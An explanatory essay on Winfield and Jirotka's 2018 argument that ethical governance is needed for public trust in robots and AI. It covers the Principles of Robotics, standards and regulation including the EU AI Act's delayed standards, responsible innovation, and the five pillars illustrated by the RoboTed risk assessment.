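# Winfield and Jirotka on ethical governance and trust in robots and AI

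## Robot ethics before the paper, 2010 to early 2018

Ethical governance is the set of processes, procedures, cultures and values through which an organisation tries to secure the highest standards of behaviour from itself and from the people who design its products. The roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka defined the term this way in *Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence systems* (2018), a paper in the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A*. They argued that the public will not trust robots and AI without ethical governance, and that the technology will not deliver its benefits without that trust, though they did not think ethical governance would be enough by itself. They wrote about physical robots, such as driverless cars and care robots, and software, such as digital assistants and programs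 that diagnose disease, and called them all intelligent autonomous systems.

Winfield and Jirotka came to robot ethics from different backgrounds. Winfield once introduced himself to a UK Parliament committee as "an old-fashioned chartered engineer". He had worked in industry on safety-critical systems, whose failure can injure or kill, before he returned to academia, co-founded what is now the Bristol Robotics Laboratory and became a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England. Jirotka's first degree was in psychology and social anthropology, and she then moved into computing. At Oxford, where she is professor of human-centred computing, she studied how the people who build digital technology understand their responsibility for what it does.

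### The Principles of Robotics

In September 2010, two British public research funders, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Arts and Humanities Research Council, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, the arts, law and the social sciences. The retreat produced a set of rules credited to fourteen people, including Winfield. The rules went online in 2011, but a journal version, Boden, Bryson and colleagues' *Principles of robotics*, did not appear until 2017.

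The group started from the three laws that Isaac Asimov wrote for the robots in his fiction: a robot must not harm a human, must obey orders, and must protect itself, in that order of priority. Boden and colleagues thought the laws unworkable. No robot can know all the ways in which a person might come to harm, and even people get confused about what an order means. Asimov's own stories are full of loopholes. The objection they thought most important was that the laws address the wrong party. Humans design and use robots, so humans have to be the subjects of any rule. Their five rules, in short form, are:

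1. Killing or injuring people should never be the sole or main purpose of a robot's design, with an exception for national security.
2. Responsibility lies with people and never with the robot, and those who design and run robots should keep them within the law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and their makers should not use an illusion of feelings to exploit vulnerable users.
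5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group had the most trouble with the fourth rule. A robot toy can comfort someone who cannot keep a pet, but once the owner is attached to it, the manufacturer could claim that the toy has needs and charge for meeting them. The group therefore allowed a robot to give an impression of intelligence, provided that its owner can find out what it really is. On the fifth rule, they thought robots should be treated like cars, for which Britain keeps a register of who is responsible, rather than like dogs and cats, whose owners are not registered.

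Alongside the rules, the group issued seven messages to roboticists that made its worry about trust explicit. In one, "Bad practice hurts us all", it warned that irresponsible colleagues could leave roboticists ignored when they spoke to the press, as the scientists behind genetically modified crops had been. The group described the rules as a living document to inform debate, and nobody was obliged to follow them. In 2016 the British Standards Institution (BSI) incorporated them into a more formal document, BS 8611, a guide to the ethical hazards of robots that Winfield had also helped to draft.

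### Standards and laws

BSI's *What is a standard?* (2021) defines a standard as "an agreed way of doing something". It may concern a product, a process or a service. BSI gathers a committee of manufacturers, users, researchers, consumers and officials, which writes the text by consensus over one to four years. BSI's *A standard for standards* (2021) defines consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition from any important interest on matters of substance, so it does not require unanimity. A standard is not binding by itself, unlike a regulation, which the same document defines as a "document providing binding legislative rules" that an authority adopts.

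In practice the distinction between standards and law is less sharp, because a law can rely on a standard. *Make best use of standards*, a guide for businesses, gives the example of motorcycle helmets, which must meet certain standards to be sold in the UK. In general a firm may fulfil its legal duties in another way, though meeting the standard is normally the best one. Even without a law, a government department or a large company can make a standard a condition of its contracts. Market pressure can also be enough. Winfield and Jirotka cite WiFi, a standard that makers of new networked devices are not legally required to adopt but that few could realistically ignore. BSI warns that meeting a British Standard does not give immunity from legal obligations.

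BS 8611 is at the less binding end of this range. It offers guidance to designers, so a robot maker could ignore it in 2016 without breaking any rule, unless a customer or regulator had separately required it.

### Responsible innovation and the AREA framework

Jirotka's contribution to the paper draws on responsible innovation, an approach from research policy also called responsible research and innovation. It means governing research by anticipating its effects and involving the people it may affect. In *Responsible Research and Innovation in the Digital Age*, Jirotka, Grimpe and colleagues (2017) trace the idea from contested sciences, first nanotechnology and then geoengineering and synthetic biology, to computing. They found that the usual ethics reviews in computing might miss a technology's wider consequences for society.

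The version of responsible innovation that British engineers met derives from *Developing a framework for responsible innovation* (2013) by Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, who developed the framework partly by working with a geoengineering project. They defined responsible innovation as "taking care of the future through collective stewardship" of science and innovation (quoted in Murphy, Parry and Walls, 2016) and gave it four dimensions: anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. EPSRC committed itself to the framework in October 2013 and restated the dimensions as plainer verbs: anticipate, reflect, engage and act (AREA).

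*Responsible innovation* (2014), by Stahl, Jirotka and colleagues, illustrates the steps with an imagined software engineer on a project to build an emotionally aware robot that would let older people live at home for longer. To anticipate, the engineer describes the robot's possible effects, intended or not. EPSRC asks for exploration at this step, not prediction. The robot is bulky and the person in its care is frail, so it might hurt them. Relatives and professional carers can direct some of its actions remotely, so the person might lose some independence in their own home.

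To reflect is to question the project, including its motives, its assumptions and what nobody yet knows. The project's purpose is to ease a predicted crisis in care, but the engineer might ask whether they want to live in a society that hands the care of its old people to machines. To engage is to discuss such doubts with people outside the laboratory, in this case older people, their families and carers. The last step, to act, is to change the work in response, since without it the other three steps would only be discussion. If older people objected to remote control, for instance, the team might add a way to refuse it or drop the feature.

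Jirotka and colleagues at Oxford and De Montfort University ran an EPSRC project from 2011 to 2013 that included interviews with 45 computing researchers, as well as with people from industry, civil society and professional bodies. Many of the researchers welcomed questions that would help them reflect on their work. They also raised difficulties that the team took seriously. Nobody can foresee all the uses of a general-purpose technology. Software can go from release to mass use in a day with hardly any oversight. So many people contribute to a system that it becomes hard to hold any one of them to account for its effects. People in the field also wanted more detailed guidance on how to work responsibly, so the team added questions about process, product, purpose and people to each of the four steps.

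Guidance cannot solve some of the problems. People in democracies seldom agree on which innovations are desirable, and, as Jirotka and colleagues concede, an organisation can stage a consultation to serve its own ends. EPSRC recommends the approach to all researchers but does not prescribe how to carry it out, and it accepts that detailed consideration may sometimes be premature or unwarranted. AREA therefore gives researchers a way to ask questions but no test that a project can fail.

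### Ten sets of principles

While responsible innovation was working its way into computing, other groups were writing principles. Winfield and Jirotka counted ten sets by December 2017.

| Set of principles | Number | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov's laws of robotics | 3 | 1950 |
| Murphy and Woods, laws of responsible robotics | 3 | 2009 |
| EPSRC Principles of Robotics | 5 | 2011 |
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principles | 23 | January 2017 |
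| ACM US Public Policy Council (computing profession) | 7 | January 2017 |
| Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence | 9 | February 2017 |
| The Future Society, draft principles | 6 | October 2017 |
| Montréal Declaration, draft principles | 7 | November 2017 |
| IEEE (engineering profession), general principles | 5 | December 2017 |
| UNI Global Union (trade unions) | 10 | December 2017 |

Seven of the ten sets of principles date from 2017, and they contain 67 of the 78 individual principles. The count came from an informal survey on Winfield's blog, *A round up of robotics and AI ethics*, which the website Robohub republished in January 2018. Winfield asked readers for omissions, and his *An updated round up of ethical principles of robotics and AI* (2019) added a set from October 2017. Ten is therefore a slight undercount, and it includes one set that its author wrote for fictional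 robots. Winfield had also helped to write the EPSRC principles and co-chaired the IEEE committee on general principles, so he was surveying some of his own work. These limitations don't change the overall trend, which is a steep rise in 2017.

Winfield and Jirotka found that the sets of principles had much in common. Under the shared principles, intelligent autonomous systems should do no harm, which includes being free of bias and deception. They should respect human rights, dignity and privacy while promoting well-being. They should also be transparent and dependable, and their human designers or operators should remain responsible for them.

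The agreement is looser than this summary suggests. On transparency, the Future Society's draft has only the sentence "AI should be transparent". Under the Asilomar principles, people should be able to find out why a system caused harm. The ACM council wanted institutions to answer for their algorithms' decisions even if they can't explain in detail how the algorithms reached them. An engineer could not tell from these three what to build. The trade unions demanded something more specific, an "ethical black box", which is a data recorder of the kind Winfield and Jirotka had proposed for robots earlier that year.

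Winfield and Jirotka wrote that "principles are not practice" and found little evidence of good practice in ethical governance. A company could endorse any of the ten lists of principles without changing how it designed, tested or sold a product, and outsiders would have no means of telling. They cited no survey of companies, so their judgement rests on a lack of visible evidence and would have missed firms that behaved well in private.

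### From Parliament to the Royal Society

The argument of the 2018 paper took more than two years to develop. In 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee held an inquiry into robotics and AI, and Winfield sent the committee *From Ethics to Regulation and Governance* in May. He noted in the abstract that EPSRC and a national network of robotics researchers had asked him for the text. The network included a shorter version in its own response.

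Winfield told the committee that ethics are the foundation of trust. He set out an early form of the 2018 paper's roadmap, in which ethics inform standards and standards underpin regulation. Whole passages of the submission reappear in the paper with little change. However, the submission does not use the phrase "ethical governance", and it mostly discusses robots, turning to software AI only towards the end. Winfield explained that most work on ethics and regulation had so far gone into robotics because a physical machine is easier to define and regulate than a program running in the cloud. He added that AI was already so widespread that it now needed attention more urgently. He also asked for a group, perhaps a Royal Commission, to work out what governance and which regulators the country needed. The committee reported that autumn and, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *Back to the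 future* (2016), proposed a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop governing principles.

By the start of 2018 Winfield and Jirotka had a draft paper, and on 1 February Winfield shared part of it on his blog. In the post, *Ethical Governance*, he quoted the draft's definition of ethical governance and listed five things that an ethical company should do, the first version of the paper's five pillars. He then asked who in robotics and AI was doing ethical governance well. He had asked the same question on Twitter about a week earlier and received quite a few nominations, and he promised to complete the post once he had looked into them. A reader later asked how the search was going and reported limited success with their own.

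Another reader wondered whether companies should have to publish their ethics training and risk assessments, much as they publish annual reports. Winfield replied that transparency reports should ideally be mandatory, but he did not think this very likely. He hoped enough companies would publish voluntarily that the rest would feel compelled to follow.

Corinne Cath, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi organised three academic workshops in 2017 and 2018 at the Oxford Internet Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, on ethical auditing, responsibility and governance, and explainable algorithms. They then edited revised versions of eight of the resulting papers, including Winfield and Jirotka's, into a theme issue of the Royal Society's journal. In her introduction, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Cath credits Winfield and Jirotka with arguing that strong principles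 are only a first step and that implementation and accountability need more work.

Cath worried more about who was setting the agenda. By her count, almost half of the 52 members of the European Commission's new expert group on AI came from industry and only four from civil society. She wanted the debate to move beyond voluntary frameworks to the question of hard regulation. Winfield and Jirotka included regulation in their roadmap, but they addressed their closing recommendations to organisations. Between the February post and the final text, they also lengthened their definition of ethical governance so that it covered instilling ethical behaviour "in both individual designers and the organizations in which they work". The journal published the paper on 15 October 2018.

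## The 2018 roadmap from ethical principles to public trust

Winfield and Jirotka called ethical governance a "necessary but not sufficient" element in building public trust in intelligent autonomous systems. A clear case of lasting, widespread trust in a technology whose makers lacked ethical governance would therefore count against their thesis, but a well-governed technology's failure to win trust would not. They accepted that there is no formula for trust. From experience, and without citing a study, they offered the rule of thumb that people generally trust a technology that brings benefits, is safe and well regulated, and has its accidents properly investigated.

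Good conduct by companies can satisfy only part of that rule. The roadmap covers the rest in three steps, starting with how ethical principles lead to regulation.

### From principles to standards and regulation

In the first step, principles lead to standards, and standards lead to regulation. One of Winfield and Jirotka's examples is ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots. The principle behind it is that such robots must be safe, but an engineer can't build or test a robot from that principle alone. ISO (2014) turned it into requirements and guidelines for safe design, protective measures and the information that users receive. The standard covers, in particular, mobile servants, physical assistants and machines that carry people. A companion document from 2020 describes test methods that a laboratory can use to check a robot against the requirements.

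Regulation begins when an authority makes compliance compulsory, for instance by refusing a licence to operate until the maker shows that the system meets the standard. Whether a care robot is regulated depends on where it works. Winfield and Studley (2023), in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI*, note that British hospitals and care homes are workplaces, so the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, would arguably be responsible for a care robot there. They say that no regulator oversees the same robot in a private home.

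Governments can also enforce a voluntary standard through procurement, which Winfield and Jirotka call a form of soft governance. For example, if a health service buys only care robots that comply with ISO 13482, a manufacturer that wants the contract has to comply and to require parts from its suppliers that make compliance possible. A large buyer can therefore change practice throughout a supply chain without any new law. However, procurement does not reach firms that never sell to the government, and it is only as strict as the buyer's checks.

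Winfield later added two other pressures in *Ethical standards in Robotics and AI*. Firms might adopt ethical standards to attract customers who care about ethics, and engineers whose professional bodies expect ethical behaviour might press their employers to adopt them. He thought licensing would suit standards on transparency and fail-safe design, and procurement would suit those on privacy and data. He offered these as suggestions and gave no figures on how many firms had adopted such standards.

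### Responsible innovation, verification and validation

The second step places responsible innovation underneath the chain. Winfield and Jirotka connect it to ethics through public engagement and open science, and to standards and regulation through verification and validation. Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it is fit for its intended use. Engineers would test a care robot, for example, against the published standard and give the results to a certifier. If the robot is safety-critical, the law may forbid its operation until the certifier is satisfied. Without such tests, a regulator would have no way to establish that the robot complies.

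In 2018 Winfield and Jirotka reported that machine learning systems were "largely regarded as impossible to verify" for safety-critical applications. The usual verification methods assume that a system's behaviour will stay the same, but a system that keeps learning changes its behaviour, which may invalidate earlier results. Engineers also could not tell from a trained neural network's internal structure why it had made a particular decision. Winfield and Jirotka thought research might solve the first problem, and suggested that developers could avoid the second by using other kinds of AI. Developers have mostly used neural networks instead, including for the large language models that spread after 2018. These problems affect robots as well as software, because embedded AI controls driverless cars and care robots.

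Winfield and Studley later added benchmarks to the diagram. A benchmark is a standardised test for comparing systems, and research communities can create one without the formal drafting and approval that a standard needs. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes test courses for mobile robots, made of wood so that other laboratories can copy them cheaply. Winfield and Studley treat benchmarks as informal standards that can provide a measurement before a committee has agreed on a requirement, but they acknowledge that benchmarks lack the rigorous review that standards bodies carry out.

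### Regulators, public engagement and trust

The third step builds public trust through regulatory bodies and public engagement. Regulators have to do their work well, and the public has to be able to see that they do.

Winfield and Jirotka took commercial aviation as their model. They argued that people trust airliners partly because they know that the industry is highly regulated and has an outstanding safety record. They credited this record to good design, tough safety certification and publicly visible accident investigations. Investigations that people see as impartial and thorough also serve a social purpose, because they provide closure and keep one crash from permanently damaging flying's reputation. Winfield and Jirotka therefore suggested that driverless cars should have a regulator similar to Britain's Civil Aviation Authority and an equivalent of the Air Accidents Investigation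 Branch.

The analogy suits some machines better than others. Drones are the easiest case because the Civil Aviation Authority already regulates them, and since November 2019 British operators have had to register and take a theory test before flying. Driverless cars still had no dedicated regulator in 2023, when Winfield and Studley described their certification as a work in progress. Software is a harder case. An aircraft accident is usually obvious, but if a biased credit-scoring program wrongly rejects a loan application, the applicant may never find out, and then nobody will call for an investigation.

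We also can't tell from aviation which part of the arrangement earns the trust. Passengers have had strict regulation and very few crashes at the same time, and many of them probably know little about the regulator. If their trust comes mostly from the safety record, then governance builds trust mainly by preventing accidents, and new rules would do little for the reputation of a technology that kept failing.

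Winfield and Jirotka argued that nobody should assume public trust in robots and AI, and that people have to act early to build it. As a warning, they cited genetically modified food, which the European public rejected in the 1990s. They also endorsed Geoff Mulgan's proposal for a "machine intelligence commission", which would lead public debates, identify risks and recommend new regulation to Parliament. The food example shows that the public can turn against a technology whose developers expected acceptance. It does not show whether better governance would have prevented the rejection, and Winfield and Jirotka, who mention the episode in one sentence, do not examine why Europeans objected.

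### The EU AI Act and the order of the chain

In *Constructing a mutually supportive interface between ethics and regulation*, Delacroix and Wagner (2021) questioned whether the first step describes how regulation comes about. They saw no clear link between the ethics and standards that Winfield and Jirotka mention and what regulators do. They also objected that Winfield and Jirotka call for strong institutional frameworks without specifying which regulatory bodies should be involved. That objection is a little harsh on the driverless car proposal, which at least describes a type of regulator, but it is fair for software. Delacroix and Wagner further argued that companies often invoke ethics to keep regulation away. When this works, adding principles would reduce regulation.

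Winfield and Jirotka had anticipated some of this. They accepted that their chain was "a simplification of a process with many intervening factors" and defended it as a way to understand the landscape of ethical governance. But a simplification can still have the order wrong, and in European product law the order is often different, as it was for ISO 13482 itself. According to the foreword to the European edition of ISO's standard (2014), the standards body CEN prepared that edition under a mandate from the European Commission and the European Free Trade Association. It was meant to give manufacturers one means of meeting the safety requirements of the EU's Machinery Directive, which had been adopted in 2006, eight years before the standard.

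The EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose, repeats this pattern on a larger scale. Ethical principles did come first. The Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the law. But the legal duties came before the supporting standards.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on these standards, the Commission sends a request to CEN and its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, whose joint committee drafts what EU law calls harmonised standards. The Commission reviews each finished text and, if it reflects the law accurately, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements and bear the burden of showing otherwise. The Commission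 asked for standards in ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

The standards bodies did not keep up with the law. The table's main source is the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. The dates of the first standard come from the monitoring service Digital Policy Alert.

| Date | Law | Standards |
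|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Negotiations continue | Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | |
| June 2025 | | After a missed deadline, Commission allows until August 2025; the bodies miss that too |
| July 2026 | Amending regulation postpones high-risk duties | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard |
| August 2026 | Most of the Act's other rules apply | |
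| October 2026 | | First standard takes effect; the rest remain in development |
| December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act | |
| August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in regulated products | |

The first standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its work up to the required level. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) describes the standard as translating legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify.

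The delay in standards affected the law. In the preamble to the amending regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), European Union legislators named late standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than expected. The Commission had proposed that the high-risk duties begin only after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council and the Parliament both rejected this and chose fixed dates, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Unless legislators amend the Act again, companies will have to comply from those dates even if the remaining standards are late.

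These events count against the claim that standards lead to regulation, but they support the claim that regulation is hard to apply without standards. Winfield and Studley came closer to the second claim in 2023, when they wrote that standards "underpin" regulation because regulators rely on them for the specifications they measure systems against. On that reading, the diagram shows what depends on what, and the order in which the documents appear matters less.

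Winfield and Studley were also hopeful that regulators could use existing standards. By their count, the main international committee on AI had published 20 since 2018 and was developing 30 more. The Commission found that existing standards did not always fit. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, had different goals and definitions from the quality management that the AI Act requires, so the Commission requested a new one. By October 2026, it had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models. It instead pointed developers to a voluntary code of practice, but following the code does not give them a presumption of conformity.

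When standards follow the law, the people who draft them decide much of what the law means in practice, so the public has an interest in how they work. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, questioned the Commission about the transparency and inclusiveness of the process for developing AI standards. The inquiry led to a request for more openness about that process, announced on 27 November 2026 in the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*. Winfield and Jirotka had asked for transparent regulators with links to the public, and in the EU that demand now extends to standards committees.

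Robot developers can also be left out of the process. Drukarch, Calleja and Fosch-Villaronga argue that tools for complying with robot rules often work from the top down, so policymakers miss what developers know about where the rules don't fit their machines. Their project explored whether such tools could also carry information back to policymakers, using ISO 13482 as one of its cases. ISO is revising that standard, and by mid-2026 it had a final draft awaiting approval that widened the scope from personal care robots to service robots in personal and commercial use.

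### Evidence on governance and trust

Even a complete set of laws and standards would not show that the roadmap's last step, to public trust, works. Winfield and Jirotka relied on Eurobarometer, the European Commission's series of opinion surveys, for data on public attitudes. The proportion of respondents with an overall positive attitude towards robots fell from 70% in 2012 to 64% in 2014. In the 2014 survey, 82% of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60% of people without it. Most respondents (89%) believed that the technology needs careful management.

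The gap between 82% and 60% might mean that contact with robots makes people like them. It might equally mean that people who already like robots are more likely to buy one or take a job that involves them. Age, education or occupation could also affect both experience and opinion. The overall figure of 64% implies that most respondents had no experience of robots, and the minority who did may have been unusual in other ways. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give robots to people chosen at random, or at least question the same people before and after they first used one.

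The fall from 70% to 64% is also hard to interpret, because two surveys do not establish a trend and neither figure shows whether governance had anything to do with the change. A positive attitude is also different from trust, since someone can think robots are good for society and still not want one to lift a frail parent out of bed. The 89% figure comes closest to supporting the thesis, but it measures demand for careful management. People may want a technology managed carefully because they distrust it, and they may still distrust it once rules are in place.

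One study Winfield and Jirotka cite deals directly with regulation, and its result complicates a simple version of their argument. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan asked people in 2016 about driverless cars that would sacrifice their own passengers to save a greater number of others. Participants approved of such cars and wanted other people to buy them, but preferred to ride in cars that protect their passengers at all costs. They disapproved of regulations that would enforce the self-sacrificing design and would be less willing to buy a car under them. Participants were judging imagined cars, and willingness to buy is not quite the same as trust. Still, their answers suggest that a rule's content can matter as much as its existence, and that a rule people endorse for everyone else may make them less willing to buy.

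A stronger test of the roadmap would give randomly chosen groups different information about how a robot is regulated, then have them decide how much to rely on it. Researchers could also track attitudes before and after a law takes effect, in countries with and without it. Either design would show whether regulation raises trust, but not whether ethical governance is necessary for trust, because governance could increase trust without being required for it.

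### Use, trust and trustworthiness

The spread of AI seems to contradict the idea that people need to see ethical governance before they will use AI. AI was already pervasive in search engines, machine translation and personal assistants in 2018, when Winfield and Jirotka found little good practice. Since then, chatbots have become widely used, while the EU's duties for high-risk systems have not yet begun.

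People can use a technology without trusting it, though. A traveller may use a translation program to order dinner but refuse to rely on it for a contract. An employee may use a chatbot because the employer requires it, and a loan applicant may have no say in whether the bank uses a scoring program. People also use technology they distrust because it is free, convenient or hard to avoid. High usage figures therefore don't disprove the claim about trust.

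The claim that the benefits depend on trust is harder to defend. Winfield and Jirotka also found it hard to see how these systems would be "widely accepted and trusted" without ethical governance. Much everyday software has been widely accepted anyway, and the people who use it presumably benefit. The argument is more plausible for their examples of driverless cars, assistive robots and medical diagnosis, because a mistake in any of these can injure someone, and a hospital or transport authority can refuse to allow the technology.

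There is also a case for aiming at trustworthiness instead of trust, because people can trust a system whether or not it and its makers deserve that trust. A company can raise trust through advertising or a friendly voice without making its product safer, so public trust shouldn't be the only measure of success. People who trust an unsafe care robot are worse off than people who are wary of it.

Winfield and Jirotka partly answer this objection. They wanted accident investigations to be robust as well as look robust, and they wrote that a company has to earn confidence in its claim to be ethical. But they framed their goal as building trust, and they did not discuss what to do when the public trusts a system too much. Regulators who aimed at trustworthiness would sometimes have to lower public trust, for example by publishing the failures of a popular product.

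## The five pillars and how organisations are held to them

Winfield and Jirotka wanted ethical governance to mean more than effective governance. A company can control its costs, document its decisions and deliver on time while building a product that hurts people. They therefore included an organisation's cultures and values in their definition, and made "the highest standards of behaviour" the goal of ethical governance. Engineers can follow a professional code of ethics on their own, but Winfield and Jirotka argued that they also need support from strong institutions and principled leaders. The five pillars describe what such an institution would do.

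### What the pillars require

Winfield and Jirotka offered the pillars as a starting point for discussion and did not say how an outsider would check each one. The checks in the table's last column are inferences from the practices.

| Pillar | What the organisation does | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Code of conduct | Publishes a code and lets staff raise concerns without fear, in confidence if necessary | The text of the code and the existence of a channel, but hardly ever whether staff dare to use it |
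| Training | Teaches everyone ethics and responsible innovation, without exception | Course content and attendance, if the organisation releases them |
| Responsible innovation | Involves outside groups, assesses the ethical risks of every new product and acts on the findings | Any published assessment, and whether the product has the promised changes |
| Transparency | Shows how it is ethical, for example by publishing its ethics board's membership and terms of reference | Whether the documents are public and detailed enough to test |
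| Sincerely valuing ethics | Treats ethics as a core value, especially among senior managers | Indirect signs only, such as a decision that costs the organisation money |

Most of these checks depend on the fourth pillar, because an outsider can't judge training or risk assessments without some record of them. The whistleblowing channel in the first pillar covers part of what publication misses, since employees see decisions that never appear in a report. Winfield and Jirotka were encouraged by news in August 2018 that Google employees had written to their leaders asking for a concrete process of transparency and oversight.

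The list changed after Winfield posted the draft in February 2018. The draft's third practice was ethical risk assessment alone. In the paper, Winfield and Jirotka widened it into responsible innovation, so that a company would also consult the people a product might affect, for example by using the AREA framework. They also added responsible innovation to the training, suggested an ombudsperson for confidential concerns, and proposed that companies gather their case studies and other evidence into an annual transparency report.

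### Assessing the ethical risks of a robot teddy bear

The third pillar has the most detailed method. Engineers already assess safety risks by listing what could go wrong, judging how likely and how serious each hazard is, and deciding how to reduce the risk. BS 8611, the British guide to the ethical design of robots, extends this procedure to ethical harm, which it defines as "anything likely to compromise psychological and/or societal and environmental well-being". The 2016 edition lists 20 hazards and risks in four groups: societal, application, commercial and financial, and environmental. The societal hazards include deception, addiction and loss of employment.

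Winfield and Winkle (2020) demonstrated the method in *RoboTed* on an imaginary robot teddy bear. The bear, RoboTed, connects to the internet, recognises its owner's face, tells stories, sings and crawls. Parents can also use it as a child minder by watching, listening and speaking through it from elsewhere. Winfield and Winkle identified 13 hazards and rated four of the risks as high.

Two of those four concern the child-minding function. Parents might come to rely on it, which Winfield and Winkle considered so dangerous that they proposed removing the function. The child might also not know whether her parents were listening, so she might tell the bear a secret while they were, or something she wanted them to know while they weren't. Winfield and Winkle proposed notifying her when the function is on and letting her hear her parents' own voices instead of the bear's. A design team would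 need only one of the two remedies, since a bear without the function could not cause this confusion.

The other high risks were weak security, which could let a stranger take control of the bear, and the lack of a data log, which would make an accident hard to investigate. Winfield and Winkle proposed strong encryption to secure the bear and an ethical black box to log its data. The black box would store only the last few hours of data, inside the bear, which limits the privacy risk of putting a recorder in a child's bedroom.

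The medium risks included a child playing with RoboTed obsessively or believing that it has feelings for her. The designers could make the bear "need to sleep" after a while and stop it from saying things like "I like you". For the environmental hazards, Winfield and Winkle suggested a wooden skeleton, replaceable parts and a repair manual for local workshops.

The exercise shows that an ethical assessment can change a design, and even remove a feature that a company might want to sell. Nobody built RoboTed or gave it to children, so the changes are untested. Winfield and Winkle acknowledged that the method is subjective. Engineers have no agreed measure of excessive trust, for example, and a hazard that troubles one family may not trouble another. Winfield and Winkle therefore advised design teams to involve a wide range of users, consult psychologists or social scientists, and repeat the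 assessment throughout the product's life. An outsider who reads a finished assessment can see whether the team considered a hazard, but has no standard scale for judging whether a rating of "medium" was right.

The list of hazards also has to be kept up to date. Winfield and Winkle found several that the 2016 edition of BS 8611 had missed, including weak security, the lack of data logs and products that nobody can repair. BSI replaced that edition in March 2023. According to BSI's project page for the revision, *BS 8611 Robots and robotic devices*, new types of robots had brought new ethical hazards since 2016. The revision updated the clauses on ethical measures and on verification and validation to help users identify risks. BSI cautioned that the proposed remedies may not be enough in every situation. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) describes the new edition as guidance for designers, managers,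 operators and systems integrators.

Winfield and Jirotka also pointed to IEEE 7000, a standard still in draft in 2018. IEEE (2021) published it as a process for finding out what the people affected by a system value and translating those values into engineering requirements. A vice-chair of the project reported that test users had identified ten issues per person. That suggests the process makes people look for problems, but the launch statement does not show how many they would have found without it or whether they fixed any. ISO (2022) adopted the text as an international standard but noted that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to be fair or to protect privacy, so a team could follow the process and still not know how to meet the requirements it had set.

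### An undefined goal and an untestable value

*Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, by Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues at the University of Turku, cites Winfield and Jirotka's definition of ethical governance as one source for its own summary of AI governance as tools, rules, processes, procedures and values. But in a separate 2022 article, the same group objected that the definition's goal, "the highest standards of behavior", was underdefined. An organisation can't tell from the phrase whose standards count as the highest or when it has met them.

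The Turku group preferred a goal with three parts: an organisation's use of AI should fit its strategy and values, comply with the law, and meet the ethical principles that the organisation follows. An auditor could check most of this, but the goal is also less demanding, because a company with weak principles could easily meet it. Mäntymäki and colleagues later developed a governance model with industry partners and tested it with a large Finnish financial company. The model includes designating an owner for every AI system, a definite task that an organisation has either completed or not. Winfield and Jirotka's pillars include some equally definite tasks, such as publishing a code, but their overall goal doesn't specify how good the code has to be.

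The fifth pillar has a different problem because it depends on sincerity, which Winfield and Jirotka conceded is "hard to evidence". They warned that ethical governance might be a smokescreen for what a company really values, such as returns to shareholders. A company could publish an admirable code, train all its staff and release a few flattering case studies purely for publicity. Decisions that lose a company money are better evidence, such as cancelling a profitable product after a bad risk assessment, although the company may only have feared a lawsuit.

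The case for keeping the fifth pillar is that no code covers every situation, so a company's motives affect how it behaves. When something unforeseen happens, employees tend to do what they think their managers want, and if the managers want only growth, the other four pillars will not help much. This is a reply to those who could argue that the pillar should go because motives don't matter as long as the company behaves well.

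Evidence from the period suggests that organisations could be well informed about ethics without having most of the pillars in place. *Organisational responses to the ethical issues of artificial intelligence* (Stahl, Antoniou and colleagues, 2021) reports ten case studies of European organisations, based on interviews with 42 people between June and December 2018. The interviewees knew the ethical debate and wanted to act responsibly. Some of their organisations had ethics review boards or followed codes of ethics, but overall they used only a small share of the measures recommended in the research literature. They were strongest on technical protections for privacy, such as encryption and removing names from data. In three of the cases, all the interviewees were technical experts with no background in ethics.

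In another case, a company that used AI to predict supply chain risks wanted to protect human rights but said this conflicted with the most profitable uses of the technology. The fifth pillar is about this conflict. Ten case studies can't give a rate for the whole industry, and Stahl and colleagues suspected that the organisations willing to talk to them were ahead of the rest. If so, ordinary practice in 2018 was probably weaker than they found.

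### From quality management to independent audit

By 2021 Winfield was less hopeful about voluntary practice than he had been in 2018. In a talk that Robohub published as *Ethics is the new Quality* (2021), he said he had asked for examples of good ethical governance, and none of the several people who replied had nominated an AI company.

Winfield looked for an explanation in the history of British manufacturing. In the early 1970s he had worked for a few months in a dirty, chaotic machine shop where someone seemed to get hurt every day. British cars were well designed but badly made, and buyers turned to reliable Japanese ones. British manufacturers responded by adopting total quality management, in which everyone from the chief executive to the cleaners shares responsibility for quality and can suggest improvements. Winfield argued that appointing an ethics officer is not enough, just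 as manufacturers had learned that appointing a quality inspector was not enough. He also argued that the five pillars match the practices of quality management one for one, including the need to believe in it.

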